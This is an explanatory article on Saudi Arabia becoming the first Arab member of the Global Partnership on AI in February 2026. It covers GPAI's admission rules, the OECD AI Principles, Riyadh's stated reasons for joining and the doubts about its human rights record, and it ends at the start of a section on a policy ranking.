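# Saudi Arabia's accession to the Global Partnership on AI

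## The announcement in New Delhi and the organisation Saudi Arabia joined

In February 2026 Saudi Arabia became the first Arab country to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. GPAI's secretariat is based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris, whose 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Saudi Arabia is not an OECD member. A state body, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), represents the country in GPAI.

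GPAI's member governments meet to discuss AI policy and to commission reports, databases and practical tools. GPAI does not pass laws or license AI systems. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, more than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society advise the members. The members share a commitment to the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding standard from 2019 that covers, among other things, human rights and democratic values. Much of the argument over Saudi membership concerns that commitment.

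### The order of events in February 2026

Malta joined at the same time as Saudi Arabia, and its government announced the news first. In its press release of 13 February, *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), the economy minister Silvio Schembri announced that GPAI had formally accepted the country's application. GPAI's ministers welcomed Malta a week later, on 20 February. This fits the partnership's procedure, in which a working body called the Plenary decides on new members and the ministers, meeting as the GPAI Council, welcome them afterwards. The Plenary had therefore presumably approved the Saudi application before 20 February too, though the exact day is less clear than for Malta.

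India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology hosted the Council's meeting in New Delhi on Friday 20 February. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and minister of science, co-chaired it. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), the ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as the latest sign of growing interest in the partnership, and called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective. They also reviewed current work, including wider tracking of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and a policy toolkit meant partly for countries outside GPAI. The co-chairs' account was published on 24 February, according to the OECD's *Summary statement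 of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026).

The Saudi Press Agency, the state news service, reported the accession on Saturday 21 February. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) carried the report the same day. Asharq Al-Awsat added that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, had made the announcement in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit. *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab country to join GPAI* (Gad, 2026) gives the fullest English account of the speech, in which Alghamdi spoke of bridging regional priorities with global responsibility and of extending the OECD's public tracker of AI incidents to cover the Middle East.

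None of these accounts gives the day of the speech, but other reports narrow it to two. *SDAIA President Dr. Abdullah Alghamdi to represent Saudi Arabia* (2026), published before the summit by the Indian state broadcaster News On AIR, said Alghamdi would attend on 19 and 20 February. He certainly spoke on Thursday the 19th, at a ministerial session. Arab News' account of that session, *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026), covers training, infrastructure and governance but does not mention GPAI, and an accession announcement would surely have led the story. The accession speech was therefore more likely on Friday the 20th, the day of the Council meeting and the day before the Saudi Press Agency's report, though Thursday remains possible.

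The two accessions brought GPAI to 46 member countries, with the European Union also taking part. Malta's press release that month gives 44, the total before either country joined, and several Saudi reports give "more than 40". The OECD timeline of its AI work goes from 44 countries in July 2024 straight to 46 in February 2026, so Malta and Saudi Arabia were the first new members in over a year and a half. Eight of the 46 are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

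Saudi Arabia first attended a GPAI meeting as a member that June, at the partnership's fifth plenary in Paris. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* names the delegate as Rehab Alarfaj, SDAIA's general manager of strategic partnerships and indices. Alarfaj asked for practical tools to apply AI principles, and wanted the tools to allow for differences in national priorities and institutional maturity.

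### SDAIA and the AI Impact Summit

A royal decree created SDAIA in August 2019 to carry out the kingdom's national strategy for data and AI, according to Indiplomacy. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board, as the Saudi daily Okaz noted in its report on the accession. He is also prime minister, so Alghamdi, who is SDAIA's president and the kingdom's representative in GPAI, is very close to the centre of Saudi power. *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes SDAIA as the leader of both the national AI strategy and the governance of AI, which means the same institution promotes the technology and oversees it.

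The India AI Impact Summit, an international conference, took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 under the theme "People, Planet, and Progress" (Riyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia Concludes Landmark Participation in India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Representatives of more than 70 countries and 25 international organisations attended, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights responsible leadership at AI Impact Summit in India* (2026).

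The summit and GPAI are separate. GPAI's Council met "on the margins" of the summit, in the OECD's phrase, because the ministers were already in New Delhi. A country could attend the summit without joining GPAI, and most of the governments there were not members when it ended.

Two different texts are called the New Delhi Declaration. Saudi Arabia was among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed one of them at the summit (GCC Business News, *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*, 2026). That text has no bearing on GPAI membership. GPAI's ministers issued the other at an earlier meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, and it set the terms on which Saudi Arabia later joined.

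### From a Canadian and French proposal to a partnership with the OECD

GPAI began as a plan by Canada and France. On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit, the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and the French president Emmanuel Macron announced a joint position on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for "human-centric" AI grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. The two countries wanted an International Panel on AI, which the Prime Minister of Canada later described as a point of reference for sharing research results and best practices.

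They announced the panel's mandate that December. The project had its present name by the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, where the leaders acknowledged it in their digital strategy, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, from the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore.

GPAI was launched on 15 June 2020. Saudi coverage describes it as "launched by the G7", which is slightly imprecise because the fifteen founders were the seven G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they committed to supporting AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values". They used these terms as the OECD's standard defines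 them, so GPAI has been tied to the OECD AI Principles since it was founded.

At first, GPAI mainly did applied research. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and their first task was to look at how AI could help with COVID-19. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the projects, and a third in Tokyo joined them later. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat but also ran an overlapping AI programme, with its own network of experts from 2020 and a working party of governments on AI governance from 2022.

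The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and GPAI's members failed to negotiate a replacement. They extended it by six months and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting arrangement. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or merging GPAI's work with the OECD's under the GPAI name. In March 2024 the members' executive council chose the merger. Ministers announced it at the GPAI summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024.

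Members call the result an integrated partnership. It brought together every OECD member and every existing GPAI member, 44 countries across six continents (OECD, 2024), "on an equal footing". The concept note that set up the new arrangement defines this phrase as making no distinctions between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation, whether or not they belong to the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The rule covers discussions, the programme of work and decisions on who else may join. Saudi Arabia therefore has the same formal standing in GPAI as France or the United States, but it gains no seat in the OECD's other work.

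In the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024, the ministers also committed GPAI to a diverse membership, with a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries, and to admitting new members by consensus (GPAI, 2024). The first two countries admitted under these terms, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both high-income economies and hardly fit that focus, though they do widen the partnership's geography, Saudi Arabia especially.

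### The OECD AI Principles

The underlying standard is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's members adopted it on 22 May 2019, after an expert group of more than 50 people had worked on it over the previous autumn and winter. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. A month later the leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies that includes Saudi Arabia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

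Governments that formally commit to the Recommendation are called its adherents, and countries outside the OECD can also adhere. Adherence is one of the conditions for joining GPAI but does not by itself make a country a member.

The first half of the Recommendation consists of five principles for everyone involved with AI:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities.
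2. Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Fairness and privacy both come under this heading.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have the information needed to challenge its output.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm.
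5. Accountability. Those who build and run AI systems should answer for them, keep a traceable record of data and decisions, and manage risks throughout a system's life.

The second half is for governments, which should:

1. invest in AI research and development;
2. foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI, with access to data, computing power and know-how;
3. shape a policy environment that enables trustworthy AI and works across borders;
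4. build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market;
5. co-operate internationally on trustworthy AI.

The second principle matters most for the Saudi case. Its text lists non-discrimination and equality, freedom, dignity, personal autonomy, privacy and data protection, diversity, fairness, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. A later addition calls for action against misinformation amplified by AI, along with respect for freedom of expression. The principle also requires safeguards, such as human oversight, against deliberate and accidental misuse.

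These duties apply to "AI actors", which the OECD defines as those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including organisations that deploy or operate one. The definition makes no exception for public bodies, so a ministry that runs a facial recognition system is an AI actor, just as the company that sold it is.

A government with money and ambition could make good progress on most of the second list without acting on the rights in the first. The drafters seem to have foreseen this selective reading. They stated that the five principles are complementary and "should be considered as a whole", and they asked governments to carry out the policy recommendations consistently with the principles. But several of the duties apply only "where feasible", or in a manner "appropriate to the context", and the Recommendation does not say who judges the context.

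The OECD has revised the text twice. The first revision, on 8 November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. It now covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "content" brought in generative AI, which produces text or images. The new definition also allows for implicit objectives and for systems that keep changing after release.

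The second revision, on 3 May 2024, added the passages on misinformation, misuse and the power to override or retire a dangerous system, and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. It also clarified what information those responsible for an AI system should disclose, and urged governments to make their AI rules work together as the number of national policies grew.

The Recommendation is a political commitment rather than binding law, and adherents are expected to "do their best to implement" it. An OECD Decision, by contrast, legally binds every member that does not abstain when the others adopt it. The Recommendation includes no penalty for governments that fall short and no court or panel to hear complaints. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report on how adherents are implementing it within five years of its revision, so the next report is due by May 2029, and at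 least once every ten years after that.

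## How Saudi Arabia qualified for membership

To join GPAI, a country must meet three conditions, agree to pay an annual fee, and win the consent of every existing member. Saudi Arabia joined about eight months after committing to the OECD AI Principles. The members' reasons for accepting the kingdom are not public.

### The conditions and the fee

The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out what applicants must "meet and sustain":

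1. They must commit to the values in the OECD AI Principles by adhering to them.
2. They must demonstrate a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", both at home and internationally.
3. They must demonstrate that they can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform GPAI's work.

Adherence is easy to verify because it is a formal act. The Recommendation invites all governments that have not yet adhered to do so, and it sets no conditions they must meet first.

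The human rights condition is much vaguer. A government can demonstrate a "proactive role" by listing its policies, guidelines and international projects. The condition names no particular rights, sets no minimum, and leaves open whether members should consider only an applicant's AI policy or also its wider conduct, such as how its police and courts treat people who speak online.

A state with Saudi Arabia's resources can easily meet the condition of nominating experts. GPAI's 2024 concept note allows experts to come from government, business, universities or civil society, and to serve without a time limit. According to the note, the government participants are often the officials in charge of national AI strategies, so SDAIA could nominate its own staff. The condition does not require experts to be independent of the government that nominates them.

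The word "sustain" implies that the conditions still apply after a country joins, but neither the OECD's membership page nor the concept note describes a later check on members or a way to suspend one that no longer qualifies. In practice, the other governments have most of their leverage before they admit a country.

Under the concept note, members also pay EUR 20,000 a year if they do not already contribute to the OECD's core budget, which pays for most of GPAI's secretariat. Saudi Arabia and Malta pay this fee, while France and Japan support the secretariat through their OECD contributions. Before 2024 the contribution was EUR 54,000. GPAI expected to save money because the merger with the OECD's own AI work removed the need for two overlapping secretariats. Either amount would hardly have influenced a Saudi decision to apply.

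### From an email to an exchange of letters

The OECD describes the admission procedure in five steps:

1. The government emails GPAI's secretariat to express its interest. It can do this at any time, because GPAI considers applications on a rolling basis.
2. A preliminary examination follows. The OECD does not explain who carries it out or what would cause an applicant to fail.
3. The country may then receive an invitation to complete an application form, with information on how it meets the conditions. GPAI may also invite it to meetings and other activities while the application is pending.
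4. The existing members receive the form as the applicant submitted it, and they decide by consensus.
5. GPAI invites a successful applicant to become a member, and the country and the OECD exchange letters to make the membership formal.

The Plenary, where all the member governments sit, decides on membership applications. It can do so at a meeting or in writing between meetings. A smaller Steering Group helps prepare the Plenary's decisions, including those on membership, but cannot make them. Business, civil society and trade unions have representatives in both bodies, so they can comment on an application but cannot block it.

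Consensus means that a decision passes only if no member objects, so a single government could have blocked the Saudi application. The published rules do not require an objecting government to give a reason.

The main document members have is the form that the applicant completes. The published procedure does not include an independent assessment of the applicant's claims, so members decide for themselves how thoroughly to check them. They can draw on their own embassies, United Nations reports or the work of human rights groups, and several GPAI members follow Saudi Arabia closely.

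### The rules before 2024

Countries that applied before the merger followed a different procedure. GPAI's 2023 guidance for applicants required governments to send a letter of intent by 1 June that year, signed by a minister or by an ambassador with equivalent authority. GPAI's Steering Committee assessed the application and made a recommendation. The ministers in the Council then decided by a two-thirds majority.

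A country did not have to adhere to the OECD AI Principles to join GPAI. It could instead endorse Annex A to GPAI's terms of reference. The concept note describes the principles in that annex as "drawn verbatim" from the OECD Recommendation, so the country accepted the same principles either way. The OECD's periodic reports on the Recommendation cover adherents, whereas a country that endorsed the annex made its commitment only within GPAI.

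The human rights criterion has hardly changed. The Steering Committee used to consider "the degree to which" an applicant took a proactive role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, and applicants must now demonstrate such a role. The new wording suggests a requirement rather than a matter of degree, but without a published threshold the difference may not matter much. The expertise criterion has changed more. GPAI used to consider the level of AI expertise "in the region", and it now asks whether the country itself can supply experts.

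GPAI's *Frame for the Letter of intent*, the template for applications under the old rules, indicates what evidence members used to request. Applicants had up to 500 words to explain why they wanted to join, and another 500 to describe their work on responsible AI grounded in human rights. They also had to name and describe their laws or policies on several groups of subjects, in up to 150 words per group. One group combined digital surveillance, restrictions on online content and access to public services. Others covered privacy and the movement of personal data across borders, open government, and digital security. Members also requested five years of government spending on AI research, along with figures on patents and advanced degrees.

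The 150-word limit left very little room to describe a country's laws on surveillance and online censorship, but the question at least required countries to address both. Both are among the subjects on which Saudi Arabia is most open to criticism. The OECD's membership page does not reproduce the current form, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia had to answer a similar question.

The present rules are formally stricter. Adherence is compulsory, so Saudi Arabia could not have joined by endorsing the annex. One objection can also keep a country out, whereas the old rule allowed the Council to outvote up to a third of its members. It is therefore unfair to say that the kingdom took an easier route than earlier members, though critics can argue that the members applied the rules too generously.

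### The Saudi route from 2024 to 2026

Saudi Arabia was working with the OECD well before it called itself a member of the Global Partnership on AI. At the third Global AI Summit, which SDAIA held in Riyadh in September 2024, Saudi Arabia and the OECD launched an Arabic-language observatory on responsible AI in the Middle East and North Africa. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) lists this as an earlier partnership between the two. In 2024, SDAIA and the OECD also signed a memorandum on monitoring AI incidents.

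In the same period, Saudi Arabia was contributing to the OECD's policy database, which also accepts contributions from governments that do not adhere to the OECD AI Principles. In January 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them, and governments that had not adhered had reported the other 170. By the time Saudi Arabia adhered, its officials were already citing a third-place ranking in the observatory that hosts the database.

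The Saudi Gazette reported Saudi Arabia's adherence on 23 June 2025. The article lists SDAIA's guidelines on deepfakes and on generative AI for the public and government bodies, as well as its accreditation of more than 45 AI companies. It also mentions a research centre on AI ethics in Riyadh under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and UNESCO's December 2024 assessment of the kingdom's readiness for AI. The GPAI application probably drew on much of this material, since it fits the requirement for a proactive role at home and abroad. This is a guess, because the application form is not public.

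Sources differ slightly on the total number of adherents to the Principles. In December 2023 there were 46, comprising the OECD's 38 members and eight others. The Saudi Gazette describes the kingdom as one of ten adherents outside the OECD, which would bring the total to 48, but the OECD's overview of the Principles still gave 47 in January 2026. Some counts may include the European Union while others do not, or the overview may have been out of date. The discrepancy does not cast doubt on Saudi Arabia's adherence, which GPAI required before it could admit the kingdom.

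Saudi Arabia became a member in February 2026. It may have expressed interest before it adhered, since a government can contact the secretariat at any time, but it could not have met all the conditions until June 2025. The Plenary therefore had less than eight months to approve a complete application. Asharq Al-Awsat described the June 2026 plenary as the kingdom's first "as a member", which does not rule out that Saudi officials had attended earlier meetings as guests, as the rules allow applicants to do.

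Malta took longer than Saudi Arabia to move from adherence to membership. It had adhered to the OECD AI Principles by December 2023 but joined GPAI more than two years later, in the same month as Saudi Arabia. The application dates are not public, and Malta may have applied late, so the gap does not prove that members found the Saudi case easier. Malta's government presented the acceptance as recognition of the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the country's technology regulator, much as Saudi officials credited SDAIA.

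### What is public about the decision

GPAI's only official comment on the two new members is the co-chairs' brief welcome in February 2026. The co-chairs did not explain how either country had met the conditions or mention any discussion of human rights in Saudi Arabia, although the Plenary or the Steering Group could have discussed this earlier.

GPAI appears not to have published the documents that would settle how Saudi Arabia qualified: the application form, the preliminary examination, any advice from the Steering Group and a record of the Plenary's decision. Saudi Arabia does not seem to have released its form either.

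GPAI sometimes publishes a little more about disagreements. According to the record of the Council's December 2024 meeting in Belgrade (GPAI, 2025), members were "not fully aligned" on whether to mention UNESCO's standard on AI ethics in a joint declaration. The record also includes one delegation's written reservation about the meaning of "gender", but it does not name the governments involved. A similar summary of the Saudi decision would at least show whether anyone had raised concerns, without embarrassing a particular member.

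Saudi Arabia was admitted by consensus, so no member maintained an objection to the end. Some governments may have found the Saudi evidence convincing. Others may have had doubts but wanted a broader partnership, which several delegations had called for in Belgrade. Few governments would want to be the only one blocking a G20 country with a great deal of money to invest in AI. Each of these motives would produce the same public result, so the admission is poor evidence either that all the members judged the Saudi human rights record acceptable or that they ignored it.

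### In what sense Saudi Arabia is the first Arab member

Saudi Arabia correctly claims to be GPAI's first Arab member, as Saudi Gazette reported in *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). No Arab state was among GPAI's founders or among the 44 countries in the partnership after the 2024 merger. The claim holds only for membership, because another Arab country had accepted the underlying standard four years before Saudi Arabia did.

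The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* describes Egypt as the first Arab and African country to adhere to the Recommendation, in 2021. But Egypt is not on GPAI's July 2026 list of members. The table shows the position of twelve countries outside the OECD. For most of them, the middle column gives the latest date for which the OECD has named every adherent.

| Country | Adherent to the OECD AI Principles | GPAI member in July 2026 |
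|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes, by December 2023 | Yes, by July 2024 |
| Brazil | Yes, by December 2023 | Yes, by July 2024 |
| Egypt | Yes, since 2021 | No |
| India | Not by December 2023 | Yes, since 2020 |
| Malta | Yes, by December 2023 | Yes, since February 2026 |
| Peru | Yes, by December 2023 | No |
| Romania | Yes, by December 2023 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, since June 2025 | Yes, since February 2026 |
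| Senegal | Not by December 2023 | Yes, by July 2024 |
| Serbia | Not by December 2023 | Yes, by July 2024 |
| Singapore | Yes, by December 2023 | Yes, since 2020 |
| Ukraine | Yes, by December 2023 | No |

Adhering to the Recommendation and joining GPAI are separate steps. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered by the end of 2023 but were still outside GPAI in July 2026. India, Senegal and Serbia were GPAI members at the end of 2023 but had not adhered. They almost certainly relied on Annex A, since the concept note states that every member had accepted either the Recommendation or the annex. Some may have adhered since. Malta and Saudi Arabia are the only countries in the table that joined under the present rules, which require adherence first.

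Egypt's absence is hard to explain from public information. It met the condition on adherence long before Saudi Arabia did, and the OECD's review found that it had made progress in implementing the Principles. The fee is an unlikely obstacle, since Senegal, a poorer country, is a member. Egypt also still works with the OECD. *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in September that the two had begun what Egypt's planning minister called intensive cooperation on a national AI strategy, although the country already had one. Egypt may never have applied to GPAI, or its application may be pending or have failed to win consensus. GPAI does not announce applications before it accepts them.

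Being first therefore shows only that Saudi Arabia applied and nobody blocked it, not that it governs AI better than Egypt or accepted international principles on AI earlier. Saudi Arabia was also not the first member from the Middle East, because Israel and Türkiye were already members of GPAI through the 2024 merger, if not before.

No other Arab state appears to have joined by December 2026. The OECD's history of the partnership, as of September, lists no accessions after those of Malta and Saudi Arabia. There is no public sign of another Arab application, but the process is secret, so one could be under way. Ameerudheen (2026), in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, reported that Oman became one of 29 founding members of a different intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, at a ceremony in Shanghai in July.

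## The case for Saudi membership, as Riyadh and the partnership make it

The Saudi government and GPAI's ministers both favour the kingdom's membership, but for different reasons. The government sees it as recognition of its work on AI governance and a way to gain influence and investment. The ministers want more regions represented in a partnership whose members are mostly rich democracies.

### What Riyadh expects from membership

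The Saudi Press Agency gave the official reasons on 21 February 2026. According to Arab News' version of the report, the kingdom will help to shape international AI standards, support responsible AI and strengthen cooperation between countries. The agency also expected membership to help Saudi Arabia attract "high-quality global investment". It linked the accession to Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. Under the programme, the government wants to develop advanced technology at home and increase the digital economy's share of GDP.

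The investment argument is plausible. Foreign companies like predictable rules, and a government that joins GPAI has publicly accepted principles that most rich countries share. But Saudi Arabia had accepted those principles eight months earlier, so it is unclear what further assurance GPAI membership gives an investor. GPAI does not inspect or certify its members' rules. The agency also named no investor or sum of money in its report.

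The Saudi Press Agency wrote only of contributing to standards. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* claimed that the kingdom gains "direct influence" over international policies and standards. That overstates GPAI's role, since it mainly produces reports, data and tools.

Alghamdi's speech in New Delhi focused more on governance than investment. According to Okaz, he said membership would strengthen the kingdom's regional leadership in responsible AI. As evidence, he cited Saudi Arabia's third place in contributions to the OECD's AI policy observatory, its plan to extend the OECD's incident tracking to the Middle East, and the Riyadh Charter on AI. Gad adds that he mentioned the kingdom's role in hosting and leading international AI conferences.

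Other countries would probably benefit most from the incident tracking, since a tracker that misses most incidents in a region is less useful to everyone. When SDAIA announced an agreement with the OECD on this work in September 2024, it argued that the Middle East had little data on AI incidents and policies, and that Arabic-speaking countries should be able to contribute to global knowledge about them and learn from it. Still, SDAIA signed the agreement well over a year before Saudi Arabia joined GPAI, so the work did not depend on membership.

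The claim that accession recognizes Saudi leadership in AI governance is weaker. Middle East AI News wrote that the accession highlights Saudi Arabia's role as "a global leader in AI governance", and Okaz called the kingdom a model for others to emulate. But GPAI's co-chairs did not praise Saudi governance in their brief welcome, so the idea that members see the kingdom as a leader comes from Riyadh and the Saudi press.

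### The Riyadh Charter

The Riyadh Charter is a set of ethical principles on AI for the Islamic world. SDAIA produced it with the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), which has 53 member states.

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) records that the organisation's Executive Council considered an outline of a "Draft Charter of Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse" in December 2022. The aim was a framework for using AI in education, science and culture in line with the Islamic world's values. By the time SDAIA and ICESCO launched it as the Riyadh Charter at the Global AI Summit in September 2024, its purpose was broader. ICESCO (2024) described it as a global framework for developing AI in line with those values and for promoting inclusive and sustainable development.

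MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI* lists the charter's principles, which include integrity and fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and accountability, and humanitarian values. Most of these have a close counterpart in the OECD AI Principles. But "humanitarian values" is looser than the OECD's "human rights and democratic values", and a government could endorse it without accepting anything about democracy.

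Alghamdi told his audience in New Delhi that 53 Islamic countries had adopted the charter. That fairly describes the vote, since ICESCO's member states approved the charter unanimously at an Executive Council session in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). But a vote in ICESCO's council does not change any country's laws. In December 2025, nine months after news of the vote, SDAIA and ICESCO signed another agreement "to adopt and implement" the charter (ICESCO, 2025), so much of the practical work evidently remained.

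Part of that work is an index of AI in the Islamic world. According to Leaders MENA, SDAIA spokesman Majid Al-Shehri said at the index's launch in Baku that it would turn the charter's principles into measurable indicators and roadmaps. If ICESCO publishes the results by country, outsiders will have a better way to judge the charter than the number of governments that voted for it.

The charter supports one part of the Saudi case by showing that Riyadh can bring together a large group of governments, most of them outside GPAI, around a text on AI ethics. That ability could be useful to GPAI, which has few members in the Middle East and Africa. The charter is much weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia or the other signatories govern AI well.

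### Riyadh's work with UNESCO and the United Nations

The kingdom has courted UN bodies at least as actively as the OECD, mainly through the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh, which works under UNESCO's auspices. ICAIRE focuses on policy advice and on building skills in AI ethics, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia third country in the world to join OECD's AI Policy* (2024). UNESCO chose it as a regional and global partner for its work on the subject, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Third Globally in OECD AI Policy Observatory*.

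Saudi officials also often mention the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Participants at the first Global AI Summit, held in Riyadh in 2020, discussed the idea of such a body, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced one in 2023. Alghamdi presented the two events as connected, though their order does not prove that the Riyadh discussion had any effect. SDAIA later took part in the body's work and hosted what the Saudi Gazette described as the world's largest consultation on the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

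SDAIA and UNESCO organised UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the kingdom hosted from 14 to 17 September 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026)). At the opening ceremony on 15 September, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, warned that governance was struggling to keep up with AI and called for countries to take part in it more equally. Alghamdi argued that governments should share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts (Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026)). SDAIA's delegate had asked for much the same at the GPAI plenary in June.

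Many governments would agree with Alghamdi, and the OECD Recommendation allows for differences in context. But a government can use "cultural context" to justify either protecting a right in a different way or refusing to protect it at all. In the remarks that Xinhua reported, Alghamdi did not say how he would distinguish between the two.

Saudi officials treated the forum, like the GPAI accession, as confirmation of the country's standing. The culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, said hosting it reflected the kingdom's advanced international position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, 2026). ICAIRE made a similar claim in Hassan's *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (2026).

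The SDAIA spokesman Saeed Al-Shahrani said in Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية انتقلت من تبني تقنيات الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى أطر حوكمته* (2026) that the kingdom had moved from adopting AI to helping develop the rules for it. He noted that SDAIA began work on ethical principles in 2021, the year UNESCO's members adopted theirs, and published them in 2022. That was earlier than most countries, though the OECD had adopted its own principles in 2019.

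This diplomacy shows that Riyadh takes the subject seriously and spends money on it. It also made the GPAI application look like a natural next step. But almost every country belongs to UNESCO, so working with it doesn't require passing a test like the one GPAI sets for applicants.

### Why the partnership wants more members

GPAI's own argument for expansion is that it can hardly present its work as a worldwide approach to AI without more members from outside the OECD, to which 38 of its 46 member countries belong. This argument has little to do with Saudi Arabia in particular.

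The 2024 merger, which put governments outside the OECD on an equal footing, was partly a response to this. In February 2026 the ministers called the merger a success. According to the OECD's account of their meeting, they wanted expansion to ensure that "a diversity of national and regional perspectives" informs a shared approach to AI.

A Saudi delegation that attends every plenary should make it easier for the OECD to consult the Middle East on AI policy. In early 2026, the OECD interviewed 14 officials and development agency staff to design its AI policy toolkit, which helps governments find gaps in their policies. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, six came from Asia and the Pacific, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, two from Europe and one from the Middle East, who replied in writing. The OECD also plans to collect more examples of policies from outside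 its membership.

However, one government cannot represent a region. Saudi Arabia is far richer than Egypt or Morocco and can afford data centres and research programmes that they cannot. Its advice on AI policy may therefore be a poor guide for most Arab countries. GPAI would learn more from two or three Arab members with different incomes and political systems.

GPAI would be the wrong instrument if breadth were the only goal, because far more countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact from the February summit. When the declaration came out, 86 countries and two international organisations supported it, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a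 UN agency. It includes every GPAI member except Argentina and Türkiye, along with 46 countries outside the partnership.

| | GPAI | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 46 | 90 |
| Arab countries | Saudi Arabia | Egypt, Morocco, Oman, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| African countries | 1 (Senegal) | 12 |
| China, Russia and Iran | None of them | All three |
| Human rights | Part of the OECD AI Principles | No mention |
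| What governments take on | Adherence to the Principles (for new members), a fee and regular joint work | Support for voluntary initiatives |

The United States, China, Russia and Iran could all accept the declaration because it required none of them to change anything. TRT World noted that it had no concrete commitments. Its endorsers "take note" of several voluntary projects, such as a network of scientific institutions and a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, and promise to respect national sovereignty. The declaration does not contain the words "human rights" or "privacy".

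GPAI's ministers want the partnership to grow without ending up with a text like the New Delhi Declaration, so they have made it a condition that expansion should be "on the basis of shared values". By admitting Saudi Arabia, the partnership gains a region and a wealthy, active member, but its claim to stand for more than that declaration depends on new members taking the OECD AI Principles seriously.

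### Does Saudi Arabia rank third in the world?

The most precise-sounding evidence in the Saudi case is a ranking that Alghamdi announced on 16 December 2024 at a UN conference on internet governance in Riyadh. Alghamdi said Saudi Arabia was third, behind the United States and the United Kingdom, in the AI Policy Observatory, the website that hosts the OECD's policy database.

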